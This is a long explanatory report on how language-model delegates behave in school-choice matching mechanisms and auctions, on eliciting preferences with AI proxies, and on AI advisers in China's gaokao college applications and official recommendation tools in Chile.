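| Top trading cycles | yes | 56–72% in one experiment, 87–96% in another | mostly 70–90% for Gemini |

The first two rows are the most reliable comparison because the models received the instructions from the experiment by Cerrone and her co-authors and played markets modelled on theirs. The other rows compare experiments with different instructions. Across the wider literature, people report truthfully under deferred acceptance between 30% and 72% of the time, so the models reported truthfully more often than any of those groups.

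People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism, where lying can help, than under the ordinary one, where it can't. The models showed the opposite pattern, as the theory predicts, but many of their misreports under the efficiency-adjusted mechanism left them worse off than honesty would have.

Applicants can never gain by misreporting under top trading cycles, yet Gemini reported truthfully less often there than under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance. For GPT-5.2, the reverse was generally true. With two of the five preference sets, truthful lists would have produced a stable and efficient matching under both of these mechanisms and under plain deferred acceptance. But more models misreported under the first two, so although they were chosen for their efficiency, they produced efficient matchings less often than plain deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues suspect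 that the models either lost track of the more complicated rules or tried to be too clever, but we can't tell which from their experiment. The models made almost no errors under serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five mechanisms.

Applicants told the truth far less often under immediate acceptance than under the other rules. For three of the preference sets, the researchers compared each applicant's place with the one they would have got if everyone had been honest, and those who misreported often got a better place. People in a comparable laboratory experiment by Clayton Featherstone and Muriel Niederle also tended to misreport under this rule, but they usually failed to find the best lie.

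The models could read every rival's list in the prompt, whereas parents in Boston's West Zone group had to guess how many younger siblings would apply to the Philbrick. A model acting for a Boston family would therefore have had a harder task. The experiment shows that language models can exploit immediate acceptance when they are given rivals' lists, but it doesn't show that they can forecast demand.

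Describing the same matching problem as a different kind of market also changed the results. When the applicants were job seekers rather than students or parents, they reported their preferences truthfully about four percentage points less often on average, and efficient results were about seven points less common. The drop came mainly from GPT-5.2 and occurred even under deferred acceptance, where the share of stable matchings fell to between 85% and 95%. One guess is that career advice often tells people to aim for realistic employers, while writing about school choice more often explains why honesty is safe. Whatever the cause, a result from a school-choice prompt may not carry over to a hiring platform that uses the same rule.

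In their written reasoning, the models sometimes named the mechanism and its dominant strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. They seem to have recognised the rules from their training data. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that designers should publish clear explanations of their mechanisms so that models can learn from them. Recognising the standard rules helps less with local variants, which are common in real systems. A model that has learned that honest ranking is the best strategy under deferred acceptance might apply the lesson to a version that limits the length of the list, where it no longer fully holds.

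The one flaw in the documentation is that the appendix prints the efficiency-adjusted rules under the heading of the deferred-acceptance prompt. This is probably a printing error, because the models should have behaved the same in both conditions if they had received the same text, and their behaviour differed in nearly every setting. Only the original prompts could settle the question.

### Obvious strategyproofness

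People often misreport even in strategyproof mechanisms, where honesty is safe. In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard, obvious strategyproofness, that should make this safety easier to see. A mechanism meets the standard if, at the point where any deviation first departs from truthful play, the worst result that truthful play can still lead to is at least as good as the best result the deviation can lead to. A participant can then see that honesty is best without working through what the others might do.

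The sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. For a bidder who values the item at 10, the worst outcome of honestly bidding 10 is losing and gaining nothing, while the best outcome of bidding 20 is winning unopposed and gaining 10. Honesty is still the better strategy, but to see this the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid.

An ascending clock auction sells the item at the same price but passes the test. The price rises in steps, each bidder decides whether to stay or leave, and the last one left pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. When the price is 6, a bidder who values the item at 10 can stay and leave at 10, so the worst result of staying is a gain of zero, which is all that leaving at 6 can give. Once the price passes 10, staying can't gain anything and might lose money, and in both cases the bidder can tell the right move from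 its own value.

Deferred acceptance fails the test when students submit complete lists. In the original three-student example, c wants X, then Y, then Z, and has the lowest priority at Y. The worst result of an honest list is Z, while the best result of falsely ranking Y first is Y, which c would get if neither of the other students wanted it. So honesty is c's best strategy, but it isn't obviously best in the sense the test requires.

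In the auction, the remedy was to ask small questions in sequence instead of asking for everything at once. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that this remedy doesn't work in general for deferred acceptance. It does work if the priorities are acyclic, a condition Haluk Ergin defined in 2002. Priorities are acyclic if there are no three students such that the first outranks the second at some school, the second outranks the third at some school, and the third outranks the first at some school.

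The three-student example has such a ring because a outranks c at X, c outranks b at X, and b outranks a at Y. This ring allowed the loop of rejections through which c lost the place at X.

### Asking yes or no

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity for LLM Agents*, tested language models on both versions of deferred acceptance. They say nobody had tested the obviously strategyproof version in an experiment before, with people or machines. Their market has four students, A to D, and four schools with one seat each. The schools' priorities are acyclic. A and B hold the top two places at every school, with A ahead at w and y and B ahead at x and z. Behind them, C outranks D at w and x, and D outranks C at y and z.

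The mechanism begins with the students who have top priority at some school, here A and B. A first says whether w is A's favourite among the remaining schools, and then whether y is. If A says yes to either, A gets that school at once and leaves. If A says no, all the schools remain open to A. B then answers the same questions about x and z. If both students say no throughout, A's favourite must be x or z, and B's must be w or y. Both can then have their favourites, and C and D have no claim to either school because they rank below A and B everywhere. The mechanism repeats the procedure with the students and schools that are left. When one student has top priority at every remaining school, that student chooses among them.

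Answering honestly is obviously safe. If w is A's favourite, saying yes secures it. If it isn't, A can say no and still fall back on w later, so an honest no never leaves A with anything worse than w.

In the three-student example, a and b also want each other's schools, but c ranks between them at X and could object to the swap. A city that gives priority to siblings at one school and to neighbours at another will usually have rings like this, so most school districts can't use the yes-or-no version. A country that ranks all applicants by one exam score has no rings.

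Zhu and colleagues used four models, mostly from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma, an open model with 27 billion parameters. They left out the strongest reasoning models because they wanted to study errors and expected those models to make few. Each prompt gave the student's true ranking and priorities, along with a remark about which schools most applicants favoured. This remark is irrelevant under deferred acceptance, but a model might use it if it doesn't recognise that honest ranking is safe.

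The error rate was the share of school pairs that a submitted list put in the wrong order. With complete lists, it averaged 6% for Claude, 8% for Gemini, 1% for GPT-4o and 3% for Gemma. With yes-or-no questions, it fell to zero for all four.

These percentages are not comparable with the truth-telling rates of Hoshino and colleagues. Four schools make six pairs, so a list with one swap has 17% of its pairs wrong. Gemini's average of 8% could therefore mean that nearly half of its lists contained a mistake. For GPT-4o, at most about 6% of lists could have contained one.

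The perfect score on the yes-or-no version is less impressive than it looks, because the task mostly tested reading. The prompt printed the student's ranking and then asked whether a certain school ranked highest among those remaining. Zhu and colleagues also point out that a model could reason badly and still answer correctly, because there are only two possible answers. The format could still be useful for a real delegate, which could pass such questions on to the person, who may find them easier than ranking everything in advance.

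### What the prompts changed

The yes-or-no version makes the problem easier in several ways at once. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues kept the complete-list version and added different pieces of text to the prompt. The table shows the resulting share of wrongly ordered pairs.

| Text added to the prompt | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard description) | 6% | 8% | 1% | 3% | 4.2% |
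| Tree of what happens after each acceptance or rejection | 2% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 1.7% |
| Question about the next step after a rejection | 5% | 8% | 5% | 13% | 7.8% |
| Question about the next two steps | 7% | 6% | 2% | 6% | 5.1% |
| Question about what the others will do | 8% | 5% | 4% | 4% | 5.1% |
| Question about what the others think the model will do | 13% | 7% | 2% | 14% | 9.1% |
| Statement that rejections do no harm | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

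Laying out the consequences helped every model. Prompts to look ahead or to think about rivals mostly made things worse, especially for Gemma. A short remark worked best. It begins "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" and explains that the ranking decides the order in which schools consider a student. It removed nearly all the errors without telling the model to rank honestly.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models can reason well enough but waste that ability on strategy, which the mechanism makes useless. The table is consistent with this, but the wording of the prompts may explain part of the result. The lookahead prompt ends with "Does this affect how you should rank schools?", and the prompts about rivals end with similar questions. Such a question could easily suggest to a model that the answer is yes.

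The errors of these models depended heavily on a few words around the task. The company that runs a delegate can add a sentence that reduces these errors, but a family can just as easily undo its effect by mentioning that a school is very popular and asking whether that matters. Explanations seem to help people less. In a paid laboratory experiment by Gonczarowski and others, a menu-based explanation improved subjects' understanding of the mechanism but changed their behaviour only modestly.

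### Second-price auctions and a newer model

The same four models also bid in sealed second-price auctions with three bidders, each with a randomly drawn value between 0 and 49 dollars. All four bid too low on average: Claude by 0.5 dollars, Gemini by 1.6, GPT-4o by 3.3 and Gemma by 5.3. Some bids differed from the bidder's value by 10 to 20 dollars. People in laboratory auctions usually bid too high. In ascending clock auctions, the models' average shortfall shrank to between 0.1 and 1.2 dollars, and the very large errors disappeared.

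Prompts had similar effects here. Showing the models a tree of outcomes reduced the average shortfall from $2.67 to $1.13, but the tree came with a "key insight" explaining that the bid doesn't set the price, which gave the models part of the reasoning. Asking them to think about the other bidders made them bid even lower.

The September 2026 update of *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) added OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, which made almost no errors in second-price auctions. Its bids differed from its values by 0.2% on average, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o, 55% for the small open model Llama-3-8B, and roughly 5.7% for people. The researchers estimated the human figure from published statistics.

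GPT-5-mini was just as accurate when truthful bidding was not the best strategy. In theory, each bidder in a three-person first-price auction should bid two-thirds of their value if the others do the same, and GPT-5-mini came within 0.1% of that. Its truthful bids in the second-price auction therefore seem to reflect skilled play for the principal rather than a habit of honesty. By the same logic, better models should make strategyproof mechanisms work more smoothly and put more pressure on mechanisms that aren't strategyproof. Hoshino and colleagues reach a similar view from their results on immediate acceptance, and argue that markets full of AI agents will need stricter guarantees of strategyproofness than human markets do.

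In the clock auction, GPT-5-mini stated the dominant strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so Shah and colleagues have no clock bids from it. In a real auction, the person it represented would have won nothing despite its correct analysis.

Neither experiment on deferred acceptance included a model with extended reasoning. GPT-5-mini's bidding in auctions suggests, though only indirectly, that such a model would make few errors with a textbook matching rule. Top trading cycles would be a more informative test, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini both had trouble with it.

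### Finding out what the principal wants

A real delegate has to get a ranking from a person who may never have made one, and how well it does this limits how good the match can be. If the model gets the ranking wrong, reporting it truthfully leaves the person no better off.

People find ranking hard even when they do it for themselves. Rusak, Manning and Horton (2025), in *AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs*, asked 781 workers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to rank 50 typical tasks from the site. Most sorted a few favourites to the top and left the rest in the random order they first appeared in. The stakes were higher in a companion study, where MBA students had days to rank 31 assignments that would determine their course projects, but they too left much of the list unsorted.

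Before ranking any tasks, the workers described their likes and dislikes in a few sentences, as if advising a friend who would choose tasks for them. A language model used each description to estimate a numerical value for how much the worker would value each task. The rankings based on these estimates correlated strongly with the workers' own. The correlation was stronger for workers who had put more effort into ranking, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from careless rankings and not from the model.

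Because the rankings were too incomplete to serve as the truth, Rusak and colleagues added a second test. They grouped the workers into simulated markets of 50 people and 50 tasks and worked out the task each worker would get in three ways:

- Serial dictatorship used the workers' own rankings.
- A pseudo-market used the model's numbers. In this design, which Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 1979, everybody gets the same amount of artificial money and spends it on chances at the tasks they want.
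- In a simple application game each worker applied for one task, with a lottery if several chose the same one.

Two days later 704 of the workers came back and picked their favourite from the resulting tasks, without knowing which method had produced which.

When few people wanted the same tasks, workers tended to prefer the result of the application game, which usually gave them their first choice. When competition was greater, they favoured the pseudo-market or serial dictatorship. Workers' judgements of their own results are evidence that a short description can contain enough information for a useful match. But this comparison doesn't show how well the model inferred their preferences, because the pseudo-market and serial dictatorship differed in their rules as well as their data. Running the same mechanism on both kinds of preference list would test this more fairly.

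The pseudo-market also takes into account how much more one option is worth than another, which a ranked list leaves out. Written descriptions could supply this information with little effort. But the pseudo-market is not strategyproof, so people who understood it might exaggerate these differences.

Manning, Rusak and Horton have since repeated the exercise with 10 to 100 options. According to Strange Loop Canon, the effort people put into ranking levelled off as the list grew, while a written description kept working, because a model can assess one more option with almost no extra work.

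*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* provides other evidence, using simulated people in an auction where bidders can bid on combinations of goods. Ten goods make 1,023 combinations, too many to ask about one by one. An older type of proxy asks for the value of a combination, then removes one item at a time and checks whether the value drops. The language-model proxy first asks an open question, then guesses the values of combinations that the person hasn't mentioned. In one of the paper's illustrations, a shopper called Carlos likes only red fruit, a fact that applies to every basket in the market. The best language-model proxy reached nearly efficient results with up to five times fewer questions.

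The designers also had the proxy multiply its estimates by 0.75 so that it wouldn't bid more than the person was willing to pay. This is sensible, but the proxy therefore reports less than its best estimate, by a margin the person never chose.

Other language models simulated the bidders, each answering from a short written description, and the designers assumed they all told the truth. Real people contradict themselves, and some may have reasons to mislead their own delegate. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) describes a similar proxy for allocating university courses and also relies on simulated students.

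In Strange Loop Canon's simulation of customers and contractors, most of the gain came from the delegate reading the customer's first free-text answer well, and further conversation added little. The essay acknowledges that this may be a result of its prompts. Simulated customers also start with fixed preferences, so follow-up questions can't help them discover what they want, as they might help a parent who has never visited a school.

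Annie Liang shows in a theoretical model that if people differ in enough ways, meeting two candidates in person is better than searching through an unlimited number of AI representations of candidates, because errors in the representations grow faster than the benefits of a wider search. Her result concerns matches between people, such as dating, and schools may be easier to describe. It still suggests that a delegate will be more dependable when it ranks schools by commute, subjects and fees than when it judges where a child would be happy.

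Under deferred acceptance, students with strong priorities usually get one of their first few choices, which people rank with care. Students with weak priorities may be rejected by all of those and depend on the order of their seventh, eighth and ninth choices, which people tend to rank almost at random. A delegate could help these students most, but there is rarely a reliable human ranking of the lower choices to check the delegate's ranking against.

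## AI advisers in Chinese university admissions, 2025 and 2026

Millions of families in China now take advice about a real match from models similar to those in the laboratory markets. The laboratory models submitted complete lists to textbook mechanisms, but the Chinese match limits the length of the list and adds a rule. In 2026, 12.9 million people registered for the gaokao, the national university entrance exam, according to Education Ministry figures in Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026). Most regions released scores between 23 and 26 June, and families then had a few days to submit a list.

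### The parallel-choice rule

Each province runs its own match, and until 2001 they all used immediate acceptance. Chen and Kesten (2016), in *Chinese College Admissions and School Choice Reforms*, quote a parent whose child was among the best students in the district. The child's first-choice university rejected the application, the second and third choices were already full, and the child had to repeat the final year of school. Zhenyi Wu, then director of undergraduate admissions at Tsinghua University, proposed the parallel mechanism as a remedy. Hunan introduced it for military academies in 2001, and 28 of the 31 provinces used some version of it by 2012.

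A parallel list groups choices into bands. A candidate whom one university rejects keeps full priority at the others in the same band. Between bands the old rule still applies, so a university considers everyone who put it in their first band before anyone who put it in their second. The system is immediate acceptance if each band holds one choice, and deferred acceptance if a single band holds unlimited choices. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) describes a single band of limited length as a capped version of deferred acceptance.

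Chen and Kesten prove that only the unlimited version is strategyproof. They also prove that people can gain by misreporting in fewer situations when the band is wider. Any situation that lets someone gain under a wider band also lets someone gain under a narrower one, but the reverse is not always true. The result does not establish how large the gains are.

The bands are now very wide. A typical list has about 50 entries, and Liaoning province allows 112, according to Machine Heart's *Can AI Bridge the College Application Gap?*, an article by a Chinese AI trade publication. In many provinces each entry is a programme group, a set of majors at one university. The Education Ministry's answers to candidates' questions, which the news site Huanqiu published in 陈 (2026), in *2026高考咨询Q&A丨考生最关心的100个问题集锦·榜首问答篇(下)*, sum up the procedure as score first, follow the list, one dispatch. It works like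 this within each batch of universities:

1. The computer puts the candidates in order of total score, including any bonus points (20 at most).
2. Starting at the top, it reads down each candidate's list and sends the file to the first entry that still has room. Entries that are already full don't count as a dispatch.
3. The university decides whether to admit the candidate. If it rejects them, the file does not go to any other entry on the list, and the candidate has to wait for a supplementary round or the next batch.

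### When the truth would be safe

Every programme ranks candidates in the same order by score, at least among ordinary candidates in one province and subject track. *Comparing School Choice and College Admission Mechanisms* (2020) notes that deferred acceptance becomes a serial dictatorship when all programmes share the same ranking.

If lists had no limit and universities accepted every file they received, candidates could safely list their true preferences, because only people with higher scores could affect which places were left. Candidates would not need to know last year's cutoff (the score or rank of the last person admitted), and an adviser would only have to find out what the candidate wanted.

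### What a limited list rewards

*Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) shows that capping the length of the list removes this safety. In its example, four students compete for four seats at three schools, and one student would get her third choice with a full list. If everyone may list only two schools and lists their two favourites, she gets nothing, and the seat at her third choice stays empty. To avoid this, she would have had to foresee that neither of her favourites would admit her.

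A hypothetical example illustrates the value of foresight. A candidate values programme A at 10, programme B at 8, programme C at 4 and getting no place at 0. His chances of qualifying are 20% for A, 50% for B and 100% for C, and they are independent.

| List | Expected value |
|---|---|
| A, B, C (no limit) | 6.8 |
| A, B (his two favourites) | 5.2 |
| A, C | 5.2 |
| B, C | 6.0 |
| The best two, chosen with the cutoffs known | 6.8 |

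With a limit of two, listing his favourites is a poor strategy. If he knows only the odds, his best option is to give up on A. If he knew the cutoffs, he could do as well as he would with no limit, so in this example the adviser's forecast exactly makes up for the loss the limit caused.

The limit affects which programmes a student should list, but not the order to list them in. Haeringer and Klijn prove that a student never loses by ranking the listed schools in order of true preference, and Chen and Kesten find the same within a band. People seem to respond to limits in roughly this way. In *Constrained School Choice* (2010), a laboratory study with the same main title as Haeringer and Klijn's paper, more subjects misreported when lists were short, mostly by adding a safety school.

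A list of fifty entries leaves far more room for error than a list of two. Candidates who already know their provincial rank can list choices ranging from ambitious to near-certain, which Chen and Kesten call a form of insurance. They show that nobody does worse than under the old rule if every family lists the place it would have got under that rule and ranks above it only programmes it prefers. The cap mainly hurts people who fill the list with programmes of similar difficulty or leave much of it blank.

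### One dispatch per batch

The single dispatch would cause problems even if lists were unlimited. Suppose a candidate will study only computing and prefers university A to university B. Her score is high enough for A's programme group, but higher-scoring candidates have taken all its computing places, leaving only places in other majors. If she lists A first, the computer sends her file there, and A returns it because she has not agreed to switch majors. B would have given her a computing place, but the computer doesn't send her file a second time.

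She missed a place at B because she listed the schools honestly. She could have agreed in advance to let A move her to another major, but she might then have ended up in a subject she would refuse to study. According to the ministry's answers, agreeing to a move also doesn't open places in majors that take only candidates who listed them. She would have done better to put B above A, so the advice to keep listed schools in their true order no longer holds either.

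Chen and Kesten's model does not cover batches or these rejections. The problem comes partly from the form. If each entry were one major at one university, the computer could skip A's computing major when it was full and go on to B's.

Families distinguish two ways of failing. Sliding out (*huadang*) means that every programme the candidate listed in a batch was full by their turn. Having the file returned (*tuidang*) means that a university received the file and rejected the candidate. An adviser can help prevent sliding out by forecasting the cutoffs of programme groups. To help prevent a returned file, it also has to forecast the cutoffs of individual majors within each group.

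### What the advisers do

Most tools start from last year's cutoffs. Because each year's exam is different, they convert the candidate's score into a provincial rank, compare it with the rank of the last person admitted to each programme in earlier years, and sort programmes into "reach", "steady" and "safe". Software has done this for years, but the newer products let families describe their wishes in ordinary language. 环球网's *AI报志愿,能否算出“最优解”?* (2025) describes a candidate in Tianjin who entered her score of 588 and said that she liked working with people and wanted to stay in a major city after graduating. The tool proposed education, law and management programmes in the usual three tiers.

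In May 2025 Tencent's QQ Browser launched an admissions agent, a program that plans and carries out several steps on its own. Alibaba's Quark browser followed in June with a model and a report-writing agent for admissions, and Baidu offered an assistant that drew on several models. According to Zhang (2026), *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao*, all three companies offered admissions services again in June 2026, and ByteDance's Doubao also offered one. All of these services are free.

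- **Alibaba's Qwen** produces a calendar of deadlines, answers questions and writes a report with recommended schools. It requires the candidate's province, subjects, score and rank, and optionally takes tuition, region, career plans and a personality test.
- **Tencent's Yuanbao** uses about 12 years of admissions data from an education website.
- **Baidu's assistant** gathers details over several turns of conversation and combines them with past cutoffs and job prospects.
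- **The Education Ministry's Sunshine service**, which it relaunched on 13 June 2026, filters programmes in 31 provincial-level regions by subject and rank, using official admissions data, and adds AI recommendations.

These tools draft lists, and the family normally enters the final version in the province's system. In June 2026, Guangdong's exam authority told candidates to file only through official channels and not to share their candidate number or password. The tools therefore act as advisers and only partly as delegates, because a parent or teacher can still change the draft. Wang Yuxin, a Tianjin student, told Xinhua before the exam that she planned to use AI to collect information but would trust her teachers and parents if they disagreed with it.

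### How many people use them

Almost all of the usage figures come from companies competing for the same users. Caixin's *Chinese Tech Giants Turn College Admissions Into Latest AI Battleground* (2026) describes the launches as part of that competition. AIbase's *gaokao volunteer application brings heat to kuaishou deep search* (2025) reports the 2025 figures for Quark, and *让AI帮填高考志愿火了* (2026), from the Guangdong news service 南方+, reports most of the 2026 figures.

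| Year | Service | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Alibaba's Quark | over 5 million reports in three days, 2.5 million of them on 25 June | Quark |
| 2025 | Baidu | over 10 million users on 25 June | media reports, via Xinhua |
| 2026 | Baidu | about 250 million users of its gaokao services | Baidu |
| 2026 | Alibaba's Qwen | 14 million people asking about the gaokao | Alibaba |
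| 2026 | Tencent's Yuanbao | nearly 80 million questions answered by the day after results | Tencent |
| 2026 | All AI application tools | over 92 million users expected | iiMedia, a market research firm |

Baidu's figure is about 19 times the number of candidates, so it must include parents and many people who looked up something else about the exam. iiMedia also estimates that 78% of candidates used AI to search for universities or draft a plan, and that more than 60% of parents treat AI recommendations as a key reference. Only Quark counts finished reports, and one family can generate several. It is unknown how many candidates submitted the list that a tool drafted.

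### When the cutoffs are wrong

An app that forecasts admission from last year's cutoffs needs the right cutoffs. Reporters at the Guangzhou newspaper 南方都市报 (Southern Metropolis Daily) posed as a Guangdong candidate with 640 points who wanted to study computing (*很多人“AI一键生成高考志愿”，专家紧急提醒*, 2026). On the 2025 table, that score gives a rank of 6,295. One app, Diebian Zhiyuan, put Peking University at the top of its list and gave a 41% chance of admission, although the university's 2025 cutoff in Guangdong was rank 105. Including Peking University would waste one entry on a long list.

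The second error is more dangerous. An app called Xing Zhiyuan gave rank 13,157 as the cutoff for computing at South China University of Technology, while the university's website gave rank 8,015. The error would not have harmed the reporters' imaginary candidate, but a candidate at rank 10,000 would have listed the programme as a safe choice and, on last year's figures, missed it by about 2,000 places.

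Both apps are much smaller than the big platforms, so the test provides little evidence about Alibaba's or Tencent's accuracy. The reporters also questioned some popular chatbots, and only a few reminded users to check the official figures.

### Accurate advice that many people follow

Forecasts based on correct data can still be wrong if enough candidates act on them. Suppose a programme has 100 seats and last year's cutoff was rank 10,000. Last year 100 candidates between ranks 9,000 and 10,000 applied, nobody with a better rank did, and all 100 got in. This year AI advisers tell everybody in that range that they are likely to be admitted, so 300 apply, spread evenly over the same ranks, or about one candidate for every 3.3 ranks.

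The computer admits candidates in rank order and fills the 100th seat at about rank 9,333. The other 200 candidates, ranked between there and 10,000, miss out on a programme the advisers said they would probably get. The advisers used accurate figures, and their advice would have been good for any candidate who was the only one to follow it.

The outcome for the 200 depends on the rest of their lists. If each had listed only this programme, none of them would get a place in the batch. If instead all 300 have the same long list, its second and third entries also have 100 seats each, and nobody else wants those seats, then candidates down to about rank 9,667 get the second programme and the rest get the third. All 300 have a place, and candidates with higher scores get earlier choices on the list. Under a rule based on a single score order, identical lists do less damage than one might expect,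 provided they are long and include programmes that are easy enough to get into.

On a real list, other candidates compete for every entry. If many candidates follow the same advice and fill all the "steady" programmes on someone's list, that person may drop to a much less attractive "safe" one. Crowding also raises the cutoffs of popular majors within a programme group, so a candidate can narrowly qualify for the group and still have their file returned.

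The 200 extra applicants must also be missing from the programmes they would otherwise have chosen, so cutoffs there fall and people with lower scores get in. Someone who was refused at rank 9,800 and had left those programmes off the list may now want a place that a lower-scoring candidate holds. This is justified envy, although it does not appear in the published match. *Reforms meet fairness concerns in school and college admissions* (2020) makes the general point that a capped version of deferred acceptance is stable for the lists people submit but not for their true preferences.

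A higher cutoff can still be correct. If the 200 extra applicants had never heard of the programme and now prefer it, rank 9,333 is the right cutoff. In that case only the forecast was wrong, and it harmed the people who relied on it when they chose the rest of their list.

The error may then carry over into the next year. Once the new cutoff of 9,333 enters the data, the advisers steer everyone below it elsewhere, and applications could fall so far that the cutoff moves back past 10,000. A large platform could dampen this swing by taking its own recommendations into account, and official tools elsewhere have tried giving advice that accounts for total demand. If the platform deliberately spread its users across programmes, it would be coordinating applicants who compete with each other for places.

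### The 2026 warnings

Teachers and journalists described this risk while families were preparing their lists. Xu Qicheng, a senior teacher in Tongling who has advised candidates for years, told 北京日报 (Beijing Daily) in *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026) that students with the same score get nearly the same suggestions because they all use the same few AI products. He expected more crowding, more sliding out and more returned files. CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) also reports fears of a surge in similar applications. *扎堆用AI填志愿或致报考撞车AI填报志愿五条实用建议* (2026), in the Hunan newspaper 三湘都市报, advised families to watch for algorithms that give everyone the same answer and to check drafts against the ministry's tool.

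Alibaba's answer to crowding is personalisation. Zheng Sishou, who manages the Qwen product, told 南方+ that two candidates with the same scores, subjects and province get completely different recommendations if their wishes differ. Chen Hao, who teaches artificial intelligence at Xidian University, agreed that individual plans could reduce crowding to some extent.

Personalised advice depends on candidates describing their wishes, and many don't. Machine Heart, citing data from the Qwen platform, reports that 35% of users enter only their province, subjects, score and rank, and only 20% give more than five conditions. An adviser has nothing to distinguish two candidates of similar rank who enter only those four items. Such candidates may still get somewhat different advice if they use different products. One mother told Beijing Daily that she had bought several companies' services and got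 a different plan from each, which made her afraid to rely on any of them.

Alibaba also tested its adviser on about 400,000 artificial candidates before the launch. Machine Heart describes this as a stress test in which the simulated users varied in their tasks, exam results and behaviour, and included awkward cases, so that engineers could find bad answers before real families saw them. The description does not mention candidates competing for the same seats, as they would in a test for herding. The training also seems to have left out the combined effect of millions of reports, because its seven reward signals, which covered matters such as factual accuracy, planning and style, appear to score one report at a time.

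The company is well placed to run the missing test. It could give the 400,000 artificial candidates realistic ranks, let them submit the lists its adviser drafts, apply the parallel-choice rule and compare the resulting cutoffs with the forecasts.

### Whether cutoffs moved

No published study appears to have measured whether AI advice changed cutoffs in 2025 or 2026. The warnings date from 23 to 27 June, before the 2026 admissions results, and are based on experience and reasoning. Neither the warnings nor the example with 100 seats can show how common or large the effect is.

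Universities publish their cutoffs, as South China University of Technology does, but researchers lack the platforms' records of what they recommended, to whom and how often. With both, a researcher could check whether cutoffs rose most at the programmes that the tools recommended most. The comparison would still need care. Xu points out that universities add and remove places every year and that majors go in and out of fashion, and either can move a cutoff without AI.

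### Free advice and paid consultants

Without AI advisers, most families would have no professional advice. Wu Jia, the head of Alibaba's Qwen business, says that fewer than 5% of families hire a planner and that a comparable service often costs more than 5,000 yuan (datayuan, *千问总裁吴嘉:为每个考生提供一位免费专业的AI志愿填报专家*). Both figures come from a company promoting a free competitor, but other reports give similar prices. An investigation by the state broadcaster CCTV found fees from 4,000 to more than 10,000 yuan, according to Sixth Tone's *Gaokao Results Trigger Wave of College Admissions Scams* (2026).

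The expensive advice is not necessarily good. CCTV found that many consultants were salespeople with less than two months in the job, and an industry insider described being shown how to fake a certificate. Some consultants used free AI chatbots to answer parents during livestreams, so a paying family may be buying answers it could have gotten for free. Southern Metropolis Daily reported that China has no official qualification for this work. It also found that several apps offering "AI" lists withheld most of the results until the user bought a membership, and that one sold sessions with consultants for 3,000 to 5,000 yuan.

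Free tools have clearly helped some families. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He, 2026) quotes Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou whose son grew up in Shanxi: "Before, we only knew about universities near home." Chatbots showed him programmes across the country that his son could get into with his score, and the son now hopes to study in Shenzhen. Quark reported that nearly half of the demand for its service in 2025 came from third-tier and smaller cities, but these places may still have been under-represented, since most Chinese people live outside the largest cities.

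The advice combines information about programmes with forecasts of admission cutoffs, and the two affect fairness differently. Information about what programmes exist and what they lead to helps one family without reducing what another knows. It may still change who gets which seat, but because someone now knows what they want. Forecasts are more of a contest because the number of seats is fixed. If a free forecast keeps a high-scoring candidate from sliding out, a lower-scoring candidate loses the place that would have been left over.

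That second effect still seems fair by the system's own standard, which is to give seats to applicants with higher scores. Boston made a similar argument about levelling the playing field. Longer lists and entries for single majors would do this more reliably than better forecasts, because families would have less to forecast.

The free tools could also create a new gap between families. Those who know that everyone else is using last year's cutoffs can look for programmes that other applicants have avoided. A good consultant, or a parent with time and contacts, is more likely to do this than a family that copies out the tool's first draft. Candidates who type in only four items probably get the most generic lists, and some of them will have nobody else to ask.

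## Official recommendation tools in New York, Chile and New Haven

The authority that runs a match knows much more about demand than a commercial adviser in China does. It has last year's lists, receives this year's as families submit them, and can rerun the assignment to see what would happen if people applied differently. Chile, New Haven and New York City have used such records to advise applicants. Their tools, which are not language models, simulate the match and then send families a warning or a short list of schools. Families still write and submit their own lists.

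### Why families stop searching

Chile assigns pupils to almost all its public and voucher-funded schools by deferred acceptance. Families may list as many schools as they like, so they can safely rank them in their true order of preference. Yet the average applicant first submits a list of only 2.8 schools, and in the main round about a fifth of applicants get into none of the schools they listed. After that round, 42% of seats in the average applicant's area are still empty.

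Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022), in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice*, explain this with a model of search. The case for a strategyproof rule assumes that families already know which schools they like. In practice they have to find out, which takes time. Suppose a family is wondering whether to look into one more school, which it would put last on its list. That school matters only if all the others reject the child, so its value to the family is:

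(risk that every listed school rejects the child) × (chance of admission to the new school) × (how much better the new school is than no place)

Suppose a new school is worth 10 to a family and would admit the child with a probability of 80%. If the true risk of rejection everywhere else is 60%, adding the school to the family's list is worth 4.8. If the family thinks the risk is only 10%, adding it seems to be worth 0.8. If the family also rates the effort of visiting and asking around at 2, it will stop searching, although it would gain by continuing.

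Optimism can also encourage search, because it makes the new school seem easier to get into. But Arteaga and colleagues prove that once a family is optimistic enough, any further optimism makes adding a school at the bottom of the list less worthwhile.

The Chilean government surveyed applicants in 2020, after the deadline but before the results. Of the families it contacted, 13% completed the survey, or 48,929 applicants. Only 17% said they knew a randomly chosen nearby school well, compared with 64% for their first choice. When explaining why they hadn't added more schools, 35% said they expected to get into one already on their list, which was the most common reason.

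Applicants who faced any real risk of going unplaced estimated their chance of a place at 76% on average, but the true average was 44%. Applicants with almost no chance put theirs at nearly 70%.

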